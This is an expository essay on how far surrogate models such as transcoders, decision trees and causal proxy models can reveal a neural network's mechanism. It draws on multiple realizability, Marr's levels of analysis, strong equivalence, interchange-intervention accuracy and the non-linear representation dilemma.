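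In the second case, the misleading feature is present in every population that scientists can test. Oh and Jin suggest the patient's posture as a possible example. Suppose that sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on signs of disease then make the same predictions for everyone. A population that broke this pattern could distinguish the networks, but finding one would turn this into the first case. Otherwise, scientists would have to add signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. Both require knowledge about the disease or the ward that the network and its explanation do not contain.

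The third case has no misleading feature. Two networks match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one is organised like the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the first network will form a true belief about the phenomenon, but with the second she would have formed a false one on equally good grounds. Oh and Jin conclude that her belief is true by luck and so is not knowledge.

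One reply is to build causal assumptions into the network, so that it can compute its answer only through parts that the phenomenon has. Oh and Jin grant that a faithful explanation of such a network may describe the phenomenon correctly. But the scientist assumed that structure when designing the network. The assumptions also constrain the network only down to some level of detail. A network forced to estimate the cloudiness of the lungs before giving a diagnosis could still estimate cloudiness in any way that fits the data. Specifying every step by hand would remove this freedom, but it would also leave nothing to discover.

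Oh and Jin therefore think that the chain can at most suggest how a phenomenon might work, and that even a suggestion needs some outside support, such as existing theory or an experiment, to be worth taking seriously.

### From a surrogate to a network

Oh and Jin examine the step from a model to a phenomenon, not the step from a surrogate to a network. In their chain, a surrogate would count as an explanation, g*, which they assume is faithful. To extend their argument to surrogates, the target network replaces the phenomenon, the surrogate replaces the model, and output fidelity replaces reliability. The argument still holds, because output fidelity does not measure how the target is organised, just as reliability does not measure how the phenomenon is organised. The practical difficulties are much smaller, since researchers can intervene on a network in ways that they cannot intervene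 on a disease.

A surrogate that relies on a misleading feature and fails on unfamiliar inputs is fairly easy to detect, because researchers can run the target network on any input and compare its output with the surrogate's. Friedman and colleagues found this failure in their simplified bracket models this way.

Features that always occur together are also less of an obstacle. An auditor who wonders whether a diagnostic network responds to posture or disease can edit an image to change only one of them, instead of waiting for an unusual patient. But the auditor still has to think of posture first, because there are too many possible images to test them all. Even a ten-by-ten image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰.

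If a surrogate matches the target's output on every input but works differently, editing inputs cannot reveal the difference, but access to the network's internals can. Oh and Jin list interventions on the phenomenon among the outside evidence that could support a claim about its structure. Researchers who have a network's weights can read every activation, set any of them to a chosen value, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. Suppose a surrogate of a loan network divides debt by income at an intermediate step. Researchers can look for an activation in the target that follows this ratio, change it, and see whether the decision changes as the surrogate predicts. The result depends on how the target is organised, which output fidelity does not measure.

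So researchers may be able to establish the missing premise, but they have to propose which activation corresponds to the ratio, and that further hypothesis could be wrong. A successful intervention on one quantity also provides little evidence about the others. And the owner of a closed model may not let outsiders intervene.

A replacement model meets part of the premise by construction. Researchers copy the target's attention layers and the order of its components, so they know that these match. Oh and Jin assume the corresponding claim about the world in their causal constraint. But copying these parts doesn't constrain the computation inside each MLP layer, where a transcoder can use whatever features fit the outputs.

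A surrogate can help researchers decide what to test even when they are uncertain whether it shares the original network's mechanism. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, defend a similar position about brains. Chess can be played with carved pieces, with coconuts or on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Still, an observer who does not know the rules can see that the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move alike. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not provide it. Similarly, a transcoder's features can suggest what the original layer computes, and researchers can then look for that computation in the layer itself.

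### Comparing at the same grain

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realizability is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that one mental state seems to have many physical bases because we describe minds coarsely and brains finely. A human and an octopus share the state of hunger only if "hunger" means something as loose as whatever leads an animal to seek food. By an equally loose standard, their brain states might count as the same too. A finer description of hunger would include which foods each animal seeks and how, and then their hunger differs along with their brains. The right level of detail, or grain, depends on the purpose of the comparison.

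Bechtel and Mundale point out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain areas in different species. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the human cortex is still in use, compared 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number. Researchers still study vision in macaques, assuming that much of what they find will also hold for people.

For surrogates, the reply corrects a careless version of the objection. The loop and the formula have the same mechanism if we describe both only as doing arithmetic on n. Described more finely, they also behave differently, because the loop takes more steps as n grows while the formula always takes three, and timing them could reveal this. The usual fidelity measures ignore running time, and they vary in how finely they compare outputs. Agreement on the top answer is a coarser match than agreement on the whole probability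 distribution, so it is weaker evidence. The claim that a network keeps a running total is fine-grained, and a coarse match does not support it. The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis are one standard way to state how fine-grained a claim is.

The meaning of "the same grain" is not always clear. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a blog post about Bechtel and Mundale's proposal, observes that vision, color vision and trichromatic vision form an obvious series from coarse to fine, and asks what the matching series of biological parts would be. The question is just as hard to answer for neural networks. A feature may be spread over many of a layer's neurons, and no rule determines whether the layer, the neuron or the feature is as fine as one step of a surrogate.

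McGrath and Russin add that the reply works poorly for artificial systems. An artificial network can share a "brain area" with a person only if the area is defined purely by its function, and an area defined that way is itself multiply realizable. If a researcher counts a transcoder as the same part as an MLP layer because it does the same job, the two match by definition, and the match doesn't show how either does that job.

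### How often real cases occur

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question the examples themselves. Polger's encyclopedia entry *Multiple Realizability* (2024) requires the physical bases to be "relevantly different", so not every difference counts. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro explain the standard behind their 2016 book on the subject. Multiple realization has the "job description" of being incompatible with theories that identify mental states with brain states, so a case that is compatible with those theories does not qualify.

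An experiment on ferrets shows how a supposed case of different mechanisms giving the same outputs can fail. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could apparently still see. Polger reports that skeptics make two replies. The ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, so the function was not fully the same. Their auditory cortex had also developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the physical basis was not clearly different.

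Both of these tests apply to surrogates. Renumbering a network's neurons does not change its mechanism in any sense that matters. A student network that often disagrees with its teacher does not perform the same function, so it is not an example of multiple realization. But this does not support using the student as a surrogate, because a partial match gives even less reason than a perfect one to attribute the teacher's mechanism to the student.

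The rarity of good examples among animals gives little reason to think that a transcoder shares its target's mechanism. Bechtel and Mundale limit their doubts to organic life, and McGrath and Russin regard artificial networks as the most plausible cases so far of human abilities with a different physical basis. Engineers also deliberately design surrogates to differ from their targets, so that the surrogates are easier to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features have no stable counterpart in the original layer, which suggests that the difference can extend to the mechanism.

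## The view that the required evidence depends on the level of the claim

Multiple realizability is a bigger problem for some claims about mechanism than for others. Someone might claim that a network keeps a running total, that it stores the total in binary, or that a particular neuron holds the total. Many cognitive scientists, and now many people who study neural networks, think that each of these claims needs its own evidence, so a surrogate can be good enough to support one but not another. They usually sort the claims by a scheme that David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982).

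### Three levels of explanation

Marr explains the scheme with a supermarket cash register. His computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. In Marr's view, these conditions define addition.

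The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. The representation matters because it makes some things easy and others hard. For example, powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal, and powers of two in binary. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the cash register, and two programmers once built a tic-tac-toe player out of wooden Tinkertoys that ran a standard algorithm.

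The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n are the same at the computational level. If a grocer uses either one to count the cans in a triangular display, the purpose of the calculation is also the same. The loop and the formula differ at the algorithmic level, because only the loop keeps a running total. At the implementation level, the loop run on a laptop has more in common with the formula run on the same laptop than with the loop worked out on paper.

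Output fidelity does not fully support even a computational claim, because it does not show why the network computes what it does. Engineers know part of the reason for a trained network, since they chose what to train it for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how useful this knowledge can be. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that should be irrelevant. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. A surrogate that counted correctly would therefore match GPT-4 well on lists of 30 letters and badly on lists of 29. Someone who knew how GPT-4 was trained would have a reason to test both lengths.

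### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asks how psychologists could show that a computer program works the way a person's mind does. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Pylyshyn calls the set of basic operations the functional architecture.

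The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence more formally. Two weakly equivalent procedures are strongly equivalent if every intermediate state S of one has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the first goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). The loop and the formula fail this test because, when n is 100, the loop passes through a hundred totals and the formula still has only three steps. The test is so strict that a program that ends by adding n is not strongly equivalent to one that ends by adding 2n and subtracting n.

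Since people's intermediate states are mostly hidden, psychologists have to look for indirect signs of them, such as how the time taken varies with the input. Pylyshyn disregards the total time, which depends on the machine, and looks at how the number of steps grows with the input. Merging a fixed sequence of steps into one leaves this pattern of growth unchanged, but replacing a loop with a single step does not. The loop and the formula therefore differ here too. Pylyshyn calls two programs "complexity equivalent" if they have the same pattern of growth, and regards this as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

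Saul Sternberg used timing in this way in a well-known experiment that Buller describes. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their reaction times rose in proportion to the length of the list, which suggests that they checked the items one by one. The digit's position on the list made no difference, so they seem to have checked the whole list even after finding the digit. But *Cognitive Architectures*, a textbook chapter, uses the same experiment to illustrate how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results. For example, people might compare the digit with all the items at once, more slowly when the list is longer.

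Errors can also show which algorithm a person is using. Pylyshyn cites studies of children's subtraction in which seemingly random mistakes followed from detailed faulty rules. For instance, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 to 52 − 17. Psychologists also get some evidence of intermediate states by recording eye movements and by asking people to think aloud, though people who think aloud leave out some steps and make up others afterwards.

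Pylyshyn argues that psychologists can treat some behavior as the output to be explained and some as a sign of how the person produced it. He is replying to critics who object that psychologists can never get beyond weak equivalence because all their evidence is behavior. A program that printed a predicted reaction time next to each answer would not explain the reaction times, however accurate it was. To explain them, a program has to take more steps on the problems that take people longer. Likewise, errors that a surrogate shares with a network are a useful sign of a shared algorithm mainly when engineers did not train the surrogate to reproduce them.

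Buller is less optimistic. If two theories predict exactly the same outputs, including the wrong ones, psychologists can't use errors to choose between them. They can use response times, but only if a given kind of step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. He argues that psychologists therefore need to know how the brain carries out each step, and cannot study the algorithm on its own.

### Evidence that a network can provide

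A standard transformer meets Buller's condition, since engineers know how much arithmetic each layer does. But it does the same amount for easy and hard prompts of equal length, so the time it takes to produce the next token provides almost no evidence about the algorithm. Models that write out their reasoning do take longer on some questions, but their written steps are not a dependable substitute. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that such reasoning is only a partial and unreliable record of the computation.

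Errors are more useful. Ku and colleagues describe models that take images and text and have to find a target among distractors. The models are highly accurate when a single feature distinguishes the target, but when only a combination of features does, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares, accuracy falls as distractors are added. People show a similar pattern when they have to process many items at once, which is usually explained by interference between items that share features. Ku and colleagues infer that the models also process the items in parallel. The inference doesn't require access to the weights, so it can be made about closed models too.

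Marr relied on similar evidence. He observed that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain combines the images from the two eyes because it did not fit the evidence from human perception. Their second account kept the computational theory and changed the algorithm.

Researchers who have the weights can also read the intermediate states directly, which is far better than asking a person to think aloud.

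Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that serves as a surrogate for people in psychology experiments. Its developers trained it on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 experiments, and it predicts choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet it often continues to fit people's choices when a task's instructions are missing or misleading. People need the instructions to know what they are choosing between, so Centaur evidently gets at least some of its answers another way. Richardson and colleagues consider it weakly equivalent to people at most.

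### A standard for each level

On this view, the evidence needed to support a claim depends on the level of the claim. Suppose a decision tree imitates a loan network by dividing debt by income and refusing applicants when the result is above 0.4. Someone could use the tree to support very different kinds of claims about the network. The table separates the basic operations from the rest of the algorithm, as Pylyshyn's definition of strong equivalence does.

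| Level | Sample claim about the network | What must match | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | It refuses everyone whose debt is more than 40% of their income | Outputs, over all the applications the claim covers | It approves an applicant whose debt is 50% of income |
| Algorithmic | It works out the ratio of debt to income, then compares the ratio with 0.4 | Intermediate quantities and the order in which they arise | It compares debt with 0.4 times income and never computes a ratio |
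| Basic operations | It gets the ratio by subtracting the logarithm of income from the logarithm of debt | The operations that make up each step | It computes the ratio without computing either logarithm |
| Implementation | Only neurons 12 and 40 in the third layer carry the ratio | The parts that do the work | The ratio is still there after an engineer removes both neurons |

A result that refuted the algorithmic claim would not refute the computational claim, because comparing debt with 0.4 times income gives the same decisions. The tree would then be a good surrogate at the computational level but a misleading one at the algorithmic level.

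*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same four levels to a real case, factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, the model receives a subject (France) and a relation (capital) and has to supply the missing attribute (Paris). One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with France, with capitals, and with both together, then combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word. A plausible basic operation is a key-value memory, in which a "key" detects a pattern in the input and a paired "value" adds associated information. An MLP layer could implement this, with the keys in its first table of weights and the values in its second.

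Vilas and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often find a part that affects the output without saying what the part does. Earlier studies had located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that locating a fact there did not guarantee that editing those layers would change it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have described the layers' role more accurately. They also want tests that a wrong account would probably fail, and they suggest first trying a method on systems whose design is already known.

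Others have used the scheme mainly to organize the field. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) surveys methods from neuroscience that could help at each level, and calls on interpretability researchers to use the levels when they design and discuss studies. It acknowledges that a single study may be unable to cover all three. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on explaining AI in roughly the same way. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that experiments with prompts and studies of a model's internals meet at the algorithmic level. These uses of the scheme make it easier to see what a study claims, but they do not provide a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm.

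### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026) propose such a test in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as an account of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction, and any network that fits the account is an implementation of it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This lets researchers ask whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is.

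In practice, they make variants of each network by altering parts that have no effect on the task. The variants should keep the original interpretation. Sun and Toneva then compare the networks' activations by measuring how well a linear equation can turn one network's into another's. In each round they ask, for each network in turn, whether it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If s is the number of times the answer is yes over n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is:

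Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Networks with the same interpretation should be as close to each other as to their own variants, so a network should be closer to its own variant in about half of the comparisons. With two comparisons in each round, s/n and the score are then both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The transformers had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and two counted to find duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants with different designs and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms,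 so the score also reflected the similarity between different ways of sorting.

They then turned to language models that had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models do this differently from the Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to understand the one with 2.8 billion. The small model would then be a surrogate for the large one, supported by evidence about its internals as well as its outputs.

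This evidence is weaker than that from the hand-written networks. Models in one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations alike even if their algorithms differed. The evidence from the variants also depends on whether earlier research correctly identified the parts that matter. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

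They also prove a limit on how different two interpretations can be:

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e

Here d(A₁, A₂) is the distance between the interpretations, measured between their sets of implementations, and r is the distance between the two networks' activations. The term e collects several sources of error, including any difference in the networks' outputs. Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. A vague interpretation has widely differing implementations, so its κ is large and the limit is loose, however similar the activations are. An extremely vague interpretation might specify only that the network somehow turns these inputs into these outputs. Every network with the right outputs would then fit it, so sharing that interpretation would amount to weak equivalence.

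### Whether the levels can be kept apart

One objection is that the levels are not independent, so nobody can settle a claim at one level while ignoring the others. Facts about a network's design can refute a computational claim, because transformers cannot compute some functions. Researchers can also build an algorithm into a computational claim without noticing. Psychologists use language models to calculate how surprising each word of a sentence is, and treat this measure, called surprisal, as a computational theory of reading. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that researchers who pick the model that best fits human data have also picked a particular algorithm.

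A match at a coarse level sometimes guarantees a match at a finer one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers pairs of networks whose activations at two adjacent layers match after a linear transformation and a shift. It proves that if the task is hard enough, the individual coordinates also match, apart from their scale.

Defenders of the scheme can accept all this. Marr himself describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Vilas and colleagues treat the connections as an advantage, since a finding at one level narrows the search at the others. Defenders deny that a match at one level is automatically enough to support a claim at the next. A theorem that connects two levels supports the inference where its conditions hold, and the researcher has to show that they do.

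A network also has more levels between its outputs and its neurons than three labels can cover. For example, if a replacement model's transcoders are accurate, their accuracy supports an algorithmic claim about the network as a chain of layers, but only a computational claim about each individual layer.

The number of levels has varied, and *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) listed four, with a separate one for the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. A defender of the view can reply that the names of the levels matter less than stating a claim precisely enough to show what would refute it. For example, "The network uses the ratio of debt to income" is too vague until someone specifies where in the process the ratio should appear and what should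 depend on it.

### Which operations count as basic

The hardest question for the scheme is which operations count as single steps of an algorithm. Marr contrasts algorithms with hardware but gives no rule for deciding this. For example, if multiplication counts as a single step, the formula takes three steps for any n. If the machine can multiply only by repeated addition, multiplying 100 by 101 takes about a hundred additions, roughly as many as the loop needs to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The number of steps then grows with n in much the same way for both programs, so timing no longer distinguishes them.

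For a neural network, one answer is the operations that the engineers programmed, such as multiplication and ReLU. This is accurate but unhelpful. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without further interpretation, we can say only that the network's vectors are its representations and that running the network is its algorithm. By that standard, a surrogate with a different design could never share the target's algorithm, and a surrogate that did share it would be no easier to interpret. Vilas and colleagues therefore distinguish the programmed parts from the basic operations that emerge in training, such as key-value memories. But researchers have to propose those emergent operations, and they may propose the wrong ones.

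Pylyshyn concedes that no definition settles which operations are basic, and that the answer depends on the theory. He offers tests instead. An operation is not basic if it passes through meaningful intermediate states, if the number of steps it takes varies with the input, or if it changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that only the content of those beliefs and goals explains. These tests can show that an analysis has stopped too early, but not that it has gone far enough.

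Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They propose an intermediate standard, which requires two systems to match on seven features of how they work on a problem, such as making and revising attempts. This may suit comparisons between people and AI agents, but it is too coarse for most surrogates. For example, the features would not distinguish the loop from the formula, because neither revises anything.

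Sun and Toneva keep the stricter aim and make the level of abstraction an explicit part of the claim. Two people who choose different levels can then reach different verdicts on the same pair of networks without contradicting each other. One may correctly say that both networks sort a list, and the other that they sort it differently. A surrogate that sorts would support the claim that the target sorts, but a claim about how the target sorts would need further evidence.

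## The view that responses to interventions must match

Suppose a network divides an applicant's debt by their income and uses the ratio to approve or reject a loan. If an engineer replaces Ann's ratio inside the network with Bob's, the output should be what it would be if Ann had Bob's ratio. Causal abstraction, a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another, uses such predictions to test claims about a mechanism. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's variables and changing the corresponding parts of the network have matching effects.

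Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the most developed statement of this view. They want to tell whether a short algorithm that people can follow is a faithful simplification of a network or a "just-so" story. To do so, they treat both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others, and compare how the two respond to the same changes. A surrogate also consists of variables and rules, so it can take the algorithm's place in the comparison.

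### Swapping a value between two runs

Consider an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

s = a + b

output = s + c

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives a chosen variable the value it has on another input, the source. On the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If the first input is the base and the second is the source for s, the algorithm computes 9 + 3 and returns 12.

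Suppose a network also adds three numbers correctly, and a researcher thinks that one of its neurons holds s. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the neuron's activation. Then she runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites the neuron with the recorded value, and runs the rest of the network. If the algorithm describes the network and she has the right neuron, the output will be 12. If the output is still 6, her claim is false.

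An output of 12 would not prove the claim. The neuron might hold b + c, with the network adding a at the end. The swap would then insert 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would return 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the value from (7, 5, 6) instead separates the two possibilities, because the algorithm predicts 15 and this network would still return 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

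IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps tested

Output fidelity is the special case of IIA in which the base and the source are always the same input. The swaps then change nothing, so IIA is the rate at which the two systems' outputs agree.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network on which the two measures differ. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. One hidden unit computes 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the other computes 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in the other, then checks whether both are true. But if the unit for x₁ takes its value from the input (1, 0) while the base input is (0,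 1), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm outputs "true". Each unit also gives a small weight to the other input, and the network needs both of these small contributions for the sum to exceed 1. Six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, so the IIA is 81.25%.

### Finding the variable in the network

Before anyone can swap a variable, they have to specify where the network represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself settle where each high-level variable is represented. An alignment specifies this by assigning a separate group of the network's quantities to each variable of the algorithm and defining how their values translate into the variable's values.

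Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for each pair, and checked by computer that it responded as the algorithm would to every swap of one or both results.

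Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons swaps too much. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They apply φ to the activations from both runs, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and apply the inverse, φ⁻¹, to turn the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search, the standard way to find φ, trains it so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. It usually allows only rotations, which turn the axes without bending or stretching the space. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, a rotation was enough to reveal the two intermediate results, which researchers had failed to find in sets of individual neurons.

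### Training a network to pass the test

The same test can serve as a training goal. In interchange intervention training, engineers choose an algorithm and assign each of the algorithm's variables a place in the network. They perform swaps during training and adjust the weights whenever the network's output differs from the algorithm's. In the network with two hidden units, a single adjustment raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

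Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the method on images made of four handwritten digits. The digit in the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. During training the network never saw certain digits in certain positions, and the test used those combinations. They compared several ways of training the same network:

| Training | Accuracy on new combinations | IIA on new combinations |
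|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus reading each digit from its assigned place | 0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus extra images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus reading each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The second row is the most relevant to inferring a mechanism. The training method in that row rewarded the network for keeping each digit's identity in its assigned place but did not require the network to use the information from there, and the network did no better than with ordinary training. Interchange intervention training also rewards the network for using the information from that place.

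The method does not always work. In a harder task, a network had to turn commands into movements on a grid. The best version produced the right sequence for only 15% of commands that needed a new direction and 26% of those that needed a longer sequence than any in training. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) observes that the method also needs someone to supply the algorithm. It makes a network follow a known algorithm but does not discover which one an existing network follows.

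### Causal Proxy Models

A surrogate needs to follow its target network, so its training must involve the target's responses. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained such surrogates for networks that read a restaurant review and predict its rating from one to five stars. They wanted to know how a network's prediction would change if the review had praised the service instead of criticising it, for example. Their data came from 2,299 reviews, which people had edited to change one aspect at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance), for a total of 15,089 texts.

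Each surrogate, or proxy, begins as a copy of the target and reserves a block of its activations, H, for each aspect. Training combines two main goals:

1. On a review x, the proxy's output should match the target's output on x.
2. On x, with H for one aspect taken from the proxy's run on another review, the proxy's output should match the target's output on an edited version of x in which that aspect has the new value.

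The proxy's input is the unedited review in both cases. Information about the changed aspect reaches the proxy only through the swapped block, so training pushes it to store the relevant information about each aspect in that aspect's block.

Wu and colleagues scored the proxies by comparing the predicted change in the target's output with the actual change when the target read the edited review. Compared with the best earlier method, the average error fell from 0.74 to 0.45 for a target based on the language model BERT, from 0.60 to 0.41 for a GPT-2 target, and from 0.73 to 0.54 for an LSTM, an older type of network. An earlier method barely improved when given the same edited reviews, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

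These results support claims about how the target responds to changes in a review. They are much weaker evidence about how the target works inside, because nobody swapped anything inside it. Training compares a swap inside the proxy with an edit to the target's input, and a target that mixed service and food together throughout could have produced the same training data. Wu and colleagues also trained a simpler proxy with no reserved blocks, using an extra word in the review to indicate which aspect had changed. This proxy did slightly better overall on the human-edited reviews, so good scores on this test evidently do not require any particular internal organisation.

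When Wu and colleagues scored the proxies with reserved blocks on how well they explained changes in their own predictions rather than their targets', the error fell to 0.36 for the GPT-2 proxy and 0.42 for the LSTM proxy. These proxies also rated reviews about as accurately as their targets, so Wu and colleagues suggest using them in place of the targets. Doing so avoids the inference from surrogate to target, much as Rudin's proposal does, but each proxy is as large as the network it replaces and most of its computation remains opaque.

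### Any algorithm fits any network

The most serious objection to causal abstraction concerns the alignment map. Nothing in the basic theory limits φ to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, with perfect IIA. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

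1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be put in a numbered list. All finite pieces of text meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the order of the computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
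5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. Because the activations identify the input, φ can calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm from them, even if the network never does. It puts this value in its own coordinate and keeps the remaining information, including the values of earlier variables, in the spare coordinates. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that may not correspond to any real input. The inverse map can send this combination to activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. The third assumption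 ensures that such activations exist.

Suppose a network adds b and c first, but all three inputs can be recovered from its activations. For (1, 2, 3), φ can compute a + b = 3 and store the result in a coordinate labelled s. When a researcher changes the 3 to 9, φ⁻¹ supplies activations that make the network return 12. The network passes a test for computing a + b, even though it never computes that sum, because φ does the addition.

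This brings back the problem that interventions were supposed to solve. Without limits on φ, a network passes the test for every algorithm with the right outputs, so passing shows only that the outputs match.

### Experiments with untrained networks

A proof that an alignment map exists does not show that training will find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks of different sizes as alignment maps. They began with a small network trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, the IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially by the third layer. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network handled each result. With the more powerful maps, the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the pattern disappeared. The most powerful map even reached an IIA of more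 than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was the sentence completion that Sun and Toneva used, in which a model must name the person who receives something. The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver was the first or the second person named and picks the other one. With random weights, the non-linear maps achieved an IIA of 100% on models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task and the IIA was somewhat lower than before training. The fifth assumption fails in all these cases, so the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply.

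A random model cannot have learned to tell givers from receivers, so φ must have supplied that part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting φ to linear maps could miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but allowing any map makes success meaningless, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

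### Replies to the theorem

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem gives no guarantee for new inputs. The map in the proof is tailored to the complete list of inputs, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. Testing on new inputs therefore detects some false alignments, but not all, since the successful maps in the main experiments also did well on sentences that were not in the training data.

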